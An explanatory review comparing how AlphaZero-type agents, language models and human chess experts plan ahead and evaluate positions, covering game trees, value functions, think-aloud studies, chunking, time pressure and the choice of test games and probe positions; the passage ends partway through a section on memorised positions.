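# Comparing how game-playing AI agents and human experts plan and evaluate positions

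## What it means to plan ahead and to evaluate a position

Before they move, skilled players of chess, Go and similar board games look ahead, imagining a move, the opponent's reply and their own next move, and judge how good the resulting positions would be. They also recognise familiar groups of pieces, called chunks by psychologists, which help bring sensible moves to mind. Psychologists have studied these abilities since at least 1946, when Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to talk through their choice of a move. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a computer could play chess by looking ahead and scoring positions, as Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026) recount in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*. Some of today's programs learned chess and Go entirely by playing against themselves, and they play better than any human. Researchers can measure how far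 ahead such a program looks and how accurately it judges a position, as psychologists try to do with people.

It is much less obvious that the human and machine numbers mean the same thing. Most of the terms needed to find out come from the game tree.

### The game tree

*Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) uses four-in-a-row, a game in which two players, Black and White, take turns placing a piece on any empty square of a board with 4 rows and 9 columns. The first to get four pieces in an unbroken line, in any direction, wins. A ply is one move by one player, so a move and its reply make two plies. The game tree starts from the current position, called the root, and branches into every position that could arise one ply later, then two plies later, and so on until every branch ends in a win, a loss or a draw.

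Such trees grow very fast. If a player has K options at each of N steps, there are K<sup>N</sup> possible sequences. In four-in-a-row the number of options shrinks by one with every piece, but from an empty board there are still 36 × 35 = 1,260 two-ply sequences and about 1.4 million four-ply sequences. Van Opheusden and colleagues put the number of unfinished positions at roughly 1.2 × 10<sup>16</sup>.

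Anyone with the whole game tree could work out exactly how good each position is by going backwards from the ends. A win for Black scores +1, a draw 0 and a win for White −1. A position with Black to move takes the highest score among the positions one ply later, because Black will choose that one, and a position with White to move takes the lowest. This rule, called minimax backup, gives each position its game-theoretic value, which is the result if both sides play perfectly.

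The first player wins Connect Four, a relative of four-in-a-row in which pieces drop to the bottom of their column, if both sides play perfectly (*AlphaZero-Inspired Game Learning*, 2022). Nobody has computed the value of the starting position in chess, though Silver, Hubert and colleagues mention a common belief that it is a draw (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017). For four-in-a-row, van Opheusden and colleagues ran a search without shortcuts for up to 200,000 steps per position and counted the few positions still undecided as draws, so a small share of their game-theoretic values are assumptions.

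Strong play is not always perfect. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) checked a self-taught program against the exact values in Connect Four and found that the program played strongly but did not reliably match them.

### Value functions and policies

A person cannot follow every line of play to the end of the game, and in most games a computer cannot either, so both need some way to score an unfinished position. A value function assigns a position a number, called the value estimate. Chess beginners learn a crude value function when they add up their pieces, counting one point for a pawn, three for a knight and five for a rook.

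The value function in van Opheusden and colleagues' model of human players looks at patterns on the board: pieces near the centre, two in a row with room to grow, three in a row with the fourth square empty, and a completed four. Without its refinements it is a weighted sum,

V(s) = Σ w<sub>i</sub> × [f<sub>i</sub>(s, Black) − f<sub>i</sub>(s, White)]

where f<sub>i</sub>(s, Black) measures how much of pattern i Black has in position s, and w<sub>i</sub> is the weight of that pattern. A positive V favours Black. The numbers have no fixed unit, so a V of 2.3 means little alone. It matters which positions the function ranks above which others, and how well that ranking agrees with the game-theoretic values.

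A policy rates moves instead of positions. It gives each legal move a probability before the player looks ahead, so a player with a good policy spends little time on hopeless moves.

### A tree with two moves

Van Opheusden and colleagues illustrate how a search works with a very small tree. Black is to move and considers two candidates, which I'll label A and B for convenience

Suppose a value function gives 2.3 to the position after move A and 1.8 to the position after move B. A player who looks no further ahead plays A. Researchers call a model myopic if it always scores each candidate move by the position right after it.

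The search goes on with the more promising move. It adds three possible replies by White to A, and the positions after them have the values 0.3, 4.8 and 5.2. Two of these are splendid for Black, but White chooses the reply and will choose the 0.3. Minimax backup therefore replaces A's 2.3 with 0.3, and B becomes the best move:

max(min(0.3, 4.8, 5.2), 1.8) = max(0.3, 1.8) = 1.8

The principal variation is the line of play that a search currently rates best for both sides. It began with A and now begins with B, so the search next examines White's replies to B. The comparison between them is a little unfair, since B's 1.8 comes from looking one ply ahead and A's 0.3 from looking two. White may have a strong answer to B as well, and if that answer lowered B's value below 0.3, A would return to the top. Van Opheusden and colleagues define planning depth as the length of the principal variation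 in the tree that their model builds.

Looking further ahead saved Black from a poor move here, but a better estimate could also have done so. A value function that accounted for White's strong reply would have valued the position after A at about 0.3, and Black would have played B after looking only one ply ahead. A player whose estimates equalled the game-theoretic values would never need to look beyond the next position.

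Black can also consider better moves first. Suppose Black has time to examine only one of White's replies. If that reply is the one worth 4.8 or the one worth 5.2, the look-ahead makes A seem even better than before, and Black plays it with more confidence. A policy that ranks the dangerous reply first prevents this. The policy also matters at the root, because Black can't search a strong move it never considers.

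Planning deeper can also hurt. The 0.3 is an estimate, and if the value function is wrong and Black is actually winning in that position, the deeper player gives up a winning move for a worse one. Planning depth is therefore weak evidence of strength unless it is reported with a measure of value quality, the correlation between value estimates and game-theoretic values.

### How AlphaZero-type agents combine a network with search

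AlphaZero, which Silver and colleagues built at DeepMind, has one neural network with two outputs, (**p**, v) = f(s). For a position s, **p** is the policy and v is a value estimate, the expected result on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) calls the parts of the network that produce them the policy head and the value head. The two outputs can conflict for the same position. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) gives an example in which AlphaZero's policy picks a winning move while its value estimate predicts a loss.

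The network guides a Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree one position at a time:

1. Starting from the root, the search follows moves that combine a high value so far, a high policy probability and few earlier visits, until it reaches a position that is new to the tree.
2. The network evaluates the new position.
3. The program adds the value to a running average for every move on the path, switching the sign at each ply because a good position for one player is a bad one for the other.
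4. After a set number of passes, the program plays the move with the most visits, or picks one at random in proportion to the visits.

Averaging behaves differently from minimax backup when the search is short, as the two-move tree shows. Suppose the search has evaluated the position after A once and each of White's three replies once. The average for A is then (2.3 + 0.3 + 4.8 + 5.2) / 4 = 3.15, which is higher than it was at the start, although White's best reply scores only 0.3. Later passes favour that reply. If the positions beyond it also score about 0.3, four more visits bring A's average down to roughly 1.7, just under B's 1.8. Even then A has most of the visits, so B needs many more before the program plays it. (AlphaZero's own values stay between −1 and 1, but the arithmetic is the same.) With few visits, an agent of this type can miss a refutation that is already in its tree.

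The network learns from the search. The program plays against itself, and training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce

l = (z − v)² − **π** · log **p** + a penalty on large parameters

where z is the final result of the game and **π** is the distribution over moves that the search produced. The value estimate moves towards the results of games, and the policy moves towards the moves that the search visited most. With time the policy gives high probability at once to moves that an earlier version found only by searching.

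The network can therefore also play without search. The simplest way is to play the move with the highest policy probability. Another is to estimate the value of the position after each legal move and play the move with the best estimate, which is myopic play with a learned value function. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) reports that the strongest chess networks that play with almost no search reach human master level.

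The effect of search on playing strength is usually measured in Elo ratings. Only the difference between two ratings is meaningful. If a player leads an opponent by d points, the expected score per game, with a draw counting as half, is 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−d/400</sup>). Equal ratings give 0.5, a lead of 100 points gives 0.64 and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. Ratings from different pools of opponents cannot be compared directly. Miłosz and colleagues give the example of a chess agent without search that was rated 2895 against people on the website Lichess and 2299 in a tournament of chess programs.

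Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, kept one trained chess network fixed and varied only the amount of search, with the program Stockfish 13 as the opponent:

| Searches per move | Elo rating | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy only) | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

The network's estimates and policy are the same in every row, so the whole gain of almost 1,600 points comes from search. Half of it comes from the first hundred searches.

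Good estimates can also make up for a smaller search. In the 100-game chess match that Silver and colleagues ran, AlphaZero examined about 80 thousand positions a second against Stockfish's 70 million, and lost no games. The balance between estimates and search varies by domain. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) introduced MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that has to learn the rules for itself. Search improved MuZero's play much less in Atari video games than in Go, and MuZero played Atari well on the policy alone. They suggest that the policy had internalised the benefits of search. Strong play without search fits that suggestion, but it would also fit a network that had learned good habits and computes nothing about the future.

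### Three readings of "like a human expert"

The claim that an agent plays like a human expert can mean that it chooses the same moves, that it gets similar scores for planning depth and value quality, or that it reaches its moves by the same procedure. People easily confuse these claims, which require different evidence.

Agreement on moves is the easiest to test. Researchers can give the agent positions from human games and count how often it chooses the same move as the person. The four-in-a-row model of van Opheusden and colleagues, with parameters fitted to each player, predicted 40.8% of moves that it had not seen. This is far above chance, though lower than one might expect from a model made for the purpose. The model also predicted human moves better than one that always makes an objectively correct move, so stronger play is not necessarily more humanlike. In chess, the program Maia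 uses AlphaZero's design but learned from human games, with the aim of matching human moves at different levels of skill.

Players who choose the same move may score the positions differently. In the two-move tree, a player who looks two plies ahead and a player who looks one ply ahead with a better value function both play B, so an observer cannot infer their planning depths from that move. Telling them apart requires positions where deeper search and better evaluation lead to different moves.

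Two players with similar scores can also choose different moves, because planning depth and value quality are averages over many positions. If one player underrates the centre and the other underrates three in a row, they can have the same value quality but will make mistakes in different positions. Other summary scores hide differences too. When Miłosz and colleagues trained a chess network further on tactical puzzles alone, its puzzle accuracy improved more than that of any other version in their study, but it lost roughly 260 Elo points.

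The procedure is the hardest to establish because it consists of the steps between seeing the position and making the move. Van Opheusden and colleagues tested their model against response times and eye movements as well as moves, since a model can predict choices correctly for the wrong reasons. Both their model and an AlphaZero-type agent build a tree with a value function. The agent differs in averaging position evaluations instead of using minimax backup, and in having a learned policy instead of discarding moves with low values. These differences would remain even if both planned to the same depth.

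Language models leave a different kind of trace, since many write out their reasoning before they move. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) ran a four-in-a-row tournament of 1,404 games among 27 language models, reconstructed search trees from their written reasoning, and found that their planning was short-sighted. A deep written search tree is therefore poor evidence that the model chose its move by looking that far ahead.

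Looking inside a network does not by itself settle the matter. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes a chess network whose learned priors override look-ahead. Miłosz and colleagues describe the same kind of failure in tactical puzzles with a single winning move. The network's middle layers often arrive at that move, but the final layer then replaces it with a safer one. A researcher who studied only the middle layers would credit the network with a move it does not play.

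## How search, memory and judgement were measured in chess players

Programmers can log every position a chess program examines, but psychologists have had to infer how human players think from what they say while choosing a move, what they remember of a position, how much worse they play when time is short, how well they judge who is ahead and how long they take. Chess suited this work because Elo ratings measure its players' skill. Grandmasters are usually rated above 2500 and masters between 2200 and 2400. Experts, whom many papers call candidate masters, are rated between 2000 and 2200, class A players between 1800 and 2000, and class B players between 1600 and 1800. The average rating is about 1500.

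Much of the work was meant to settle a dispute about why strong players play better. De Groot, and later William Chase and Herbert Simon, thought that strong players mainly recognise more patterns. In their view, familiar patterns bring good moves to mind, and a short search is enough to check them. Dennis Holding thought that strong players mainly search and evaluate better. Neither side denied that players recognise patterns as well as search and evaluate.

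### Thinking aloud

De Groot gave a player an unfamiliar position and asked for the best move, as in a competition game. The player could not touch the pieces and had to think aloud while de Groot took notes. Gobet (1998), in *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited*, repeated the experiment with de Groot's main position, recorded the players on tape and gave them at most 30 minutes. He tested 48 Swiss players, all men, with twelve at each of four skill levels.

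Gobet also printed one player's words in full, with the scoring. The player, an expert rated 2001, first talked for two minutes about the general situation, noting that White had an isolated pawn and that Black's bishop was badly placed. Then he began to calculate. He imagined taking a knight with his bishop, Black's bishop taking back, his own knight moving to the centre and Black's bishop retreating, and decided he could not make progress. Gobet counts this as one episode, a line of four plies starting from a base move, which is a move the player could make at once. After 13 minutes and 12 episodes, the player advanced a pawn, a move that scored 1 on Gobet's scale from 0 (loses) to 5 (wins). He had mentioned 52 positions and 8 different base moves. The longest lines from each episode add up to 44 plies, so his mean depth was 44/12, or about 3.7.

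The depth of a line depends on the counting rule. In one episode, the player made three moves in his head without naming Black's replies. Gobet counts only the moves that a player names, so that line has 8 plies. With the missing replies, it would have 11 and be the deepest line in the protocol.

| Average per player | De Groot: 5 grandmasters | De Groot: 5 experts | Gobet: 12 masters | Gobet: 12 experts | Gobet: 12 class A | Gobet: 12 class B |
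|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move quality (0 to 5) | 4.8 | 2.6 | 4.6 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Minutes taken | 9.6 | 12.8 | 11.3 | 14.9 | 18.5 | 16.7 |
| Positions mentioned | 35 | 31 | 58 | 58 | 57 | 34 |
| Base moves | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 6.5 | 4.8 |
| Mean depth (plies) | 5.4 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 4.6 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| Longest line (plies) | 6.8 | 6.6 | 9.1 | 8.9 | 9.0 | 6.1 |

The mean depths from de Groot's and Gobet's studies are not quite comparable. De Groot did not report mean depths, and Holding later estimated them by dividing the number of positions by the number of episodes. The same calculation would give Gobet's expert a mean depth of 4.3 plies (52/12) instead of 3.7.

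In his famous comparison of grandmasters with experts, de Groot found that the grandmasters chose much better moves, and chose them sooner, but mentioned about as many positions and looked about as far ahead. Chassy and Gobet (2011) point out in *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* that such experts are about 600 Elo points above the average player. Comparing two strong groups may therefore have masked differences in search.

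De Groot tested hardly any weak players, which later writers often left out. In the abstract of a 2008 paper that went through sixty years of citations, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet complain that people often cite de Groot as having found no difference between experts and novices. Kuperwajs and colleagues repeat the looser version in their 2026 review, writing that the experiment showed "no differences between stronger and weaker players".

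Weaker players search less deeply. Gobet found that mean search depth rose by about 0.6 ply for every 200 Elo points. In 1981, Neil Charness had found a rise of 0.5 ply, using different positions, a ten-minute limit and players rated between 1284 and 2004. In Gobet's data, the length of a player's longest line was a poor guide to skill. The longest line of all, 23 plies, came from a class A player who, Gobet thinks, did not know when to stop because he could not judge the positions he was reaching.

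It is less clear how search changes among the strongest players. Charness suggested that depth stops growing at high levels of skill. Pertti Saariluoma (1990) even found that the strongest players searched less in tactical positions. Masters looked at 52 positions on average, while his international masters and grandmaster looked at only 23.

The difficulty of the position explains at least part of this. De Groot's main position needs no more than 9 plies of calculation from someone who can evaluate the results, so a master has little reason to search further. Campitelli and Gobet (2004) used complex positions and found that skill strongly affected search depth, search speed and the number of positions searched. Their strong masters scored much higher on these measures than players in earlier studies, sometimes ten times higher. Campitelli and Gobet concluded that earlier work had vastly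 underestimated how much experts can search. Planning depth measured on a single set of positions therefore depends partly on those positions.

In a replication closer to de Groot, *Expertise in complex decision making* (2011), Connors, Burns and Campitelli recorded six grandmasters, five international masters, six experts and five class A players on two positions. The grandmasters and international masters searched faster than the others, and all four groups searched substantially faster than players in previous studies. The paper still supported de Groot's overall conclusion that recognition matters most.

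Thinking aloud shows fairly directly which moves a player seriously considered, in what order, and how often the player returned to them. It is a much weaker measure of how much the player searched. A player who sees at a glance that a move fails may never mention it, and Gobet suggests that strong players can run through several familiar plies without much conscious search. Counts of the positions mentioned are therefore best read as lower bounds. They also vary widely between players. Gobet's players mentioned between 4 and 177 positions, and the master group's standard deviation (51) was nearly as large as its mean (58). With twelve players in a group, only large differences between groups will show.

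Gobet also noticed that only two of the 48 players mentioned more than eight positions a minute, and proposed that rate as a rough limit on human thought. Six years later he and Campitelli recorded much faster search, which suggests that the rate was not a limit on either thinking or talking.

### Rebuilding a position from memory

Chase and Simon measured recognition through memory. They showed players a position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it on an empty board. Stronger players put back more pieces, but this could mean that they have better memories in general. So Chase and Simon also used scrambled boards, with the same pieces in random places. Most of the experts' advantage disappeared, as expected if experts remember familiar groups of pieces, called chunks, since a scrambled board contains few of them. Gobet (2004) notes in *Role of pattern recognition and search in expert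 decision making* that a small advantage remains on scrambled boards.

Chase and Simon identified chunks by the pauses players made while rebuilding a position, counting a pause of more than about two seconds as the start of a new chunk. Gong, Ericsson and Moxley (2015), in *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill*, compared this with a method that ignores time. They had people rebuild the same position several times and counted pieces as a chunk if they were placed consecutively on two attempts. The two methods can give different results. One participant placed the same six pieces together twice, which makes one chunk, but paused before the black rook and again before the king, so the two-second rule split them into three.

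Gong and colleagues tested 25 rated players and 25 people who could not correctly describe how a knight or a pawn moves. The two groups differed in virtually every property of their chunks on positions from real games, and more skilled players had larger largest chunks. But the non-players also produced "chunks", because anyone who places pieces in bursts will. A burst is therefore evidence of a stored pattern only if it is larger or more meaningful than a non-player's.

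Chase and Simon's theory could not explain how well experts remember boards they have seen only briefly, because it assumed that even experts need about eight seconds to store a new chunk in long-term memory. Gobet and Simon revised it in the 1990s as template theory, in which chunks that a player meets very often grow into templates with a fixed core and open slots. A template for a common opening might fix most of the pawns and leave slots for a knight or a rook that can stand in different places. Filling a slot takes about a quarter of a second. Templates also link to plans, likely moves and a judgement of who stands better, so in this theory they help a player choose a move as well as remember the board.

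Some evidence is consistent with larger units of this sort. Verbal descriptions of a position help players recall it, but only if the description comes before the position. In work by Bilalić and colleagues, players who specialise in certain openings performed about 200 Elo points better when recalling positions and solving problems from those openings than from others. Estimates of how many chunks a master holds are much less certain. They range from 10,000 to 300,000, and all come from computer simulations of the recall task.

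Chess players' recall correlates closely with their skill. Elo rating accounted for 72% of the variance in recall among 25 players whom Gobet and Simon tested, but only 29% of the variance in move quality in Gobet's thinking-aloud experiment. These results do not show that memory causes good moves. The recall score combines many pieces on several boards, whereas move quality was measured from one move in one position, which is a very noisy measure of skill.

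### Taking away the time to search

Strong players' moves should get much worse without time to search if they depend on search, but only a little worse if they depend on recognition. Calderwood, Klein and Crandall (1988) had three masters and three class B players play both fast and slow games. The class B players' moves got worse in the fast games, but the masters' did not. However, the judges, who rated the moves by eye, could not tell masters from class B players even in the slow games, which masters should nearly always win. Ratings that missed so large a difference in skill could easily have missed the effect of time.

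World champion Garry Kasparov's simultaneous matches against teams of masters and grandmasters provided a second test. In *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* (1996), Gobet and Simon reported that he performed only slightly below his usual level, at 2646 instead of 2750. Vidulich and Tsang (2026), in *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, relay the objection that a drop of this size would have moved the best player in the world to about 60th place.

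Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst (2003) used a chess program instead of judges to identify blunders. They compared the same 23 grandmasters in classical games, with about three minutes a move, and in rapid games, with less than 30 seconds. A blunder was generally a move that the program rated at least a pawn and a half worse than its best choice. The grandmasters made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in classical games and 6.85 in rapid ones, a difference Chabris and Hearst called substantial. In a reply the same year, *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, Gobet argued that players with less than a sixth of the time had made only 36.5% more blunders, and should have made far more if skill depended mainly on search. He also pointed out that this could not settle the argument, because nobody had derived from either theory how large the loss should be.

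The size of the loss also depends on which errors are counted. Vidulich and Tsang studied 20 grandmasters who had played each other in both standard games and blitz games, where they had about 7.5 seconds a move. They added up every loss the program found, not only large blunders, and divided the total by the number of moves. The average loss per move nearly doubled, from 0.20 pawns in standard games to 0.38 in blitz, and 18 of the 20 players did worse in blitz. However, the time per move also fell much more steeply than in Chabris and Hearst's comparison.

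Moxley and colleagues (2012) tested whether thinking longer about a position leads players to a better move. Players thought aloud about a tactical position for five minutes, and the experimenters used a computer to compare the first move each player mentioned with the move the player finally chose. The final moves were better, especially in hard positions, for both stronger players (average rating 2194) and weaker ones (1836). The stronger players kept their first idea 73% of the time on easy positions and 22% on hard ones. The first move mentioned is not pure intuition, however, because players spend some time taking in the position, often a minute or more, before they name a move (Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues, 2023, *Intuition in chess*).

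None of these experiments removes search without also affecting recognition. On the recognition account, players recognise patterns in imagined positions as well as on the board, so less time gives them fewer chances to recognise anything. Kuperwajs and colleagues mention experiments in which experts suffered more than novices when choosing moves under time pressure or while counting backwards. That is the opposite of what Calderwood and colleagues found, and it seems to count against a theory in which experts depend mainly on fast recognition. But counting backwards also occupies the memory in which a player holds an imagined position, so it may harm more than search.

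### Judging a position

Holding argued that evaluation was a separate skill. He gave players three minutes to say who stood better and found that better players were more often right. He and Pfau later found the same for positions that players had to imagine. This matters for search because a player who looks four plies ahead has to judge a position that is not on the board. Charness found a similar advantage in endgames, with ten seconds for each. But nobody in Holding's first experiment or in Charness's was stronger than class A.

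Chassy and colleagues tested how well 63 chess players, 17 of them rated above 2600, judged positions. Each player saw 56 positions from professional games, each for five seconds, and scored them on the seven-step scale that chess books use, from a decisive advantage for Black (−3) through equality (0) to a decisive advantage for White (+3). The error was the distance between the player's score and the one given by the program Fritz 12. Skill accounted for 44% of the variance in error. Stronger players did not take longer to answer, so their greater accuracy did not come from extra thinking time.

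The players did better on positions with fewer pieces. This fits the view that players build up their picture of a position from chunks, since more pieces should then mean more work. It is evidence against Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus's account of intuition, in which experts grasp a situation as a whole without ever breaking it into parts, because the number of pieces should not matter if they are right.

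Errors also grew as positions became more one-sided, but part of this may come from the scale. The experiment had eight positions at each of the seven steps. Someone who answered "equal" every time would be exactly right on the level positions and three steps out on the decisive ones, with an average error of 12/7, or about 1.7 steps. Cautious players show a milder form of the same pattern. Caution would not lower value quality in this way, because value quality is a correlation.

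### Thinking time

The time a player takes is easy to record, and online chess has produced a great deal of it. Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, took about 12.5 million games from Lichess and asked whether players think longer where thinking pays. They needed a measure of how much it pays in each position, and built one from the chess program Stockfish:

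benefit = U(best move after deep search) − U(best move after shallow search)

The shallow search goes one ply deep and the deep search about fifteen. U is the deep search's estimate of a move, converted into a probability of winning. In one position, the shallow search picks taking a pawn with the queen, but the deep search finds that this lets White force checkmate, so the benefit of searching deeper is large. The benefit is zero if both searches pick the same move.

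At every time limit, players took longer to move when the benefit was larger. As the benefit rose from 0 to 0.4, the average move took about 0.67 seconds longer in one-minute games and 6.7 seconds longer in ten-minute games. The relationship was stronger in better players, though Russek and colleagues call this difference modest.

Because a player cannot know the benefit of thinking in advance, the researchers also computed an expected benefit, in which each move's true value is uncertain and thinking is worthwhile if several moves might turn out to be best. This predicted thinking time better and explained why players think hard about positions where their first idea was right. The calculation still depends on the deep search, because it sets each move's uncertainty by how far the shallow estimate was off, which no player can know.

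These results describe when people think, but not what they do while thinking. They also do not show that players use their time perfectly. Given the measured disadvantage of using up time, an ideal player would speed up as the clock ran down, but the real players were slowest midway through their time.

### Recognition against search

Before looking at his 1998 data, Gobet set out what to expect if chess skill depends mainly on search and what to expect if it depends mainly on recognition. If search matters most, stronger players should mention more positions and look deeper. His masters mentioned no more positions than the experts or class A players, and they looked deeper on average but not in their longest line. If recognition matters most, stronger players should consider fewer base moves, stay with one move instead of jumping between several, and orient themselves in the position faster.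 He found all three differences, mostly between masters and class players.

This measure favours recognition, but partly because the position was easy enough that a master did not have to search much. Strong players searched far more on the complex positions in Campitelli and Gobet's study. Campitelli and Gobet concluded that strong players rely on recognition when a position is simple or time is short, and search extensively when a position is hard and there is time. Moxley's results fit this conclusion well.

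Under template theory, stored patterns can make search deeper, because moves come to mind without effort, but also shallower, because a player who already knows how to judge a position can stop there. Gobet uses these two effects to explain why grandmasters sometimes search less than masters. The explanation is plausible, but either a rise or a fall in depth can be made to fit it. His computer model SEARCH is easier to test because it predicts that average depth follows a power function of skill.

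In Gobet's experiment, Elo rating accounted for 29.2% of the variance in move quality, and still accounted for 17.6% after he controlled for mean depth, longest line and number of positions. So strong players have some advantage that these three measures miss. It may be recognition, as Gobet suspects, but better evaluation of the same positions would produce the same result. That second explanation would fit Holding's view.

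### What carries over to an agent

Judgements of positions carry over best to game-playing agents. The 56 positions and the scale that Chassy and colleagues used would work for any agent that produces value estimates. A network's estimate before search is the natural match for a person's five-second judgement, though not an exact one, because the person may calculate a ply or two in that time. The game-theoretic values of such positions are unknown, so both scores would measure agreement with a strong program.

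Move quality can also be measured in both humans and machines as the time or amount of search changes. Braun's experiment, which tested one network with different amounts of search, is the machine equivalent of comparing rapid with classical chess. Nobody knows how many fewer positions a grandmaster examines when the time per move falls from three minutes to 30 seconds, so the two curves can be compared in shape but not point by point.

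Planning depth measured from thinking aloud needs much more care to compare. An agent's tree contains every position it evaluated, whereas a protocol contains only the lines a person found worth mentioning. The agent's average depth over all positions in its tree is therefore a different quantity from Gobet's average over the longest line of each episode. Counts of candidate moves have the same problem, since a tree search may include moves that it visited only once and that a person would never mention. A language model's written reasoning is closer in form to a protocol, and the same doubts apply to it.

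Thinking time has no counterpart in an agent that makes a fixed number of passes for every move. Researchers can still measure the benefit of computation by comparing the move a network ranks highest before its search with the one it ranks highest afterwards. Chunk size is the hardest of these measures to apply to an agent, because the recall task relies on people forgetting most of a board they saw for five seconds, whereas a chess network receives the complete position every time it evaluates one.

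## Choosing the game and the test positions

Many of the problems with the chess measurements come from the game itself. Strong players have studied it for years, nobody can be certain who stands better in most positions, and a remembered opening move looks the same as a calculated one. Researchers can avoid some of these problems by choosing another game, but every game has its own drawbacks.

### What the game must offer

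Van Opheusden and colleagues wanted a game that requires thinking several moves ahead to play well but is simple enough to model. It also had to be new to the players, easy to learn and enjoyable enough that people would keep practising. Measuring the quality of value estimates also requires knowing the correct value of each position.

Psychologists often study planning with much smaller problems. In the two-step task, a participant chooses between two options, reaches one of two new situations, partly by chance, and chooses again for a possible reward. Nobody can plan more than two steps ahead in this task, so it cannot show whether experts plan further ahead than novices.

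| | Two-step task | Four-in-a-row (4 × 9) | Chess and Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room to look ahead | Two steps | Several moves | Many moves |
| Number of positions | A handful | About 1.2 × 10<sup>16</sup> unfinished | About 10<sup>43</sup> in chess, more in Go |
| Correct answers | Known from the design | Computable for almost every position | Mostly a strong program's verdict |
| New to the players | Yes | Yes, for most people | No |
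| Modelling one person's choices | Easy | Possible | Difficult |

The main drawback of four-in-a-row is that it has no masters. The "experts" in one of van Opheusden and colleagues' experiments were people who had completed five sessions, which included about three and a half hours of games. The researchers expect expertise in chess or Go to also involve knowledge of less obvious features, which players learn only through long experience or teaching. Results about expertise in four-in-a-row therefore may not hold for grandmasters.

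Players also differ in their prior knowledge of the game. Van Opheusden and colleagues' laboratory participants started with roughly the right ideas about which patterns matter. An AlphaZero-type agent starts with no such knowledge and then plays far more games than a person could. Language models may have encountered four-in-a-row in their training data, or may confuse it with Connect Four.

### Finding the correct answers

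Van Opheusden and colleagues compute game-theoretic values with the program they also use to model human players, but with its random errors and its pruning of weak moves turned off. They count the few positions this search leaves undecided as draws.

Some of those draws may really be wins. In *Solving Strong and Weak 4-in-a-Row*, Uiterwijk used an exact solver to show that the first player wins from an empty 4-by-9 board, although boards with four rows and four to eight columns were already known to be draws. If the search fails to prove a long forced win, a player who sees that win will appear wrong. These errors would occur in the positions that need the most calculation, so they could hide some of the benefit of planning deeply. Researchers can check how much this matters by recomputing value quality without the undecided positions.

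*Strongly Solving 7 × 6 ConnectFour on Consumer Grade Hardware* (Böck, 2025) describes a look-up table that gives the value of every position that can arise in Connect Four, which solving a game from the empty board does not provide. The table takes up 89.6 gigabytes and took 47 hours to compute on a single processor core. Researchers could look up any value instead of guessing. The drawback is that many people have played Connect Four since childhood.

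In chess, computers have worked out exact results for positions with seven or fewer pieces. To evaluate positions with more pieces, researchers use a strong engine such as Stockfish. They usually report mistakes as centipawn loss, the engine's evaluation before a move minus its evaluation afterwards, in hundredths of a pawn from the mover's point of view.

Engine evaluations are good enough to identify blunders and to compare averages over many positions, but small differences in a single position mean little. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) describes a position from the Ruy López, a famous opening, in which the well-known reply loses 13 centipawns according to Stockfish. A program that moved at random happened to play Stockfish's top choice and so lost nothing.

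Centipawns also exaggerate mistakes in one-sided positions. A move that reduces an advantage from nine pawns to five loses 400 centipawns but rarely changes the result. Russek and colleagues avoided this by converting evaluations into winning chances, but that makes almost every move in a decided position look equally good. An engine is also unreliable for evaluating an agent that plays as well as it does, since either could be wrong when they disagree.

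### Choosing the probe positions

An obvious set of test positions for four-in-a-row is the 5,482 that arose when 40 people played each other in van Opheusden and colleagues' first experiment. These positions are natural for people but may be unusual for an agent that has trained only on its own games. Beginners make mistakes that a strong agent does not, so the agent's network may have had little practice at judging the positions that follow. Lin et al. (2024), in *Limitations in Planning Ability in AlphaZero*, found that an agent that played four-in-a-row well failed 93% of puzzles, and unfamiliar positions are one possible reason.

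A similar problem arose in research on vision. Shimon Ullman and colleagues cropped photographs until most people could no longer recognise the object. At the critical size, a slightly smaller crop reduced the recognition rate by 0.71 on average for people, but by only 0.14 for machine vision programs. They concluded that the programs lacked something critical to human vision. In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) ran a similar search for critical crops with a neural network instead of people. The network's recognition fell by 0.99, which showed that it also had a sharp limit, but on different crops.

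Researchers can do the same with board games by taking a second set of probe positions from the agent's own games and reporting the quality of its value estimates on both sets. If the agent does much better on its own positions, its low score on positions from human games is partly due to unfamiliarity.

Value quality also depends on the mix of easy and hard positions. Suppose a set has equal numbers of wins and losses and no draws, and an agent values every position at +1 or −1. The agent is always right about easy positions and guesses on hard ones. Its value quality will be about 0.9 if a tenth of the positions are hard and about 0.5 if half are, although its judgement is the same. Value quality should therefore be compared only between players who have judged the same positions. The 5,482 positions also contain less information than the same number of independent positions would, since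 neighbouring positions in a game share most of their pieces.

To tell players apart, Van Opheusden and colleagues had people rate 84 positions, chosen because their ratings would be most informative about the parameters of the researchers' model. The set had 28 wins, 28 draws and 28 losses. It distinguishes players efficiently but does not represent the positions they usually face.

### Positions that players remember

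A player who remembers a position can choose a good move without planning. This is a particular problem with language models, because their training text contains a great deal of chess. Pleiss and colleagues tried to separate memory from reasoning with three sets of 500 positions:

- Familiar positions had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games.
- Similar positions came from ten random legal moves by each side and did not occur in the database.
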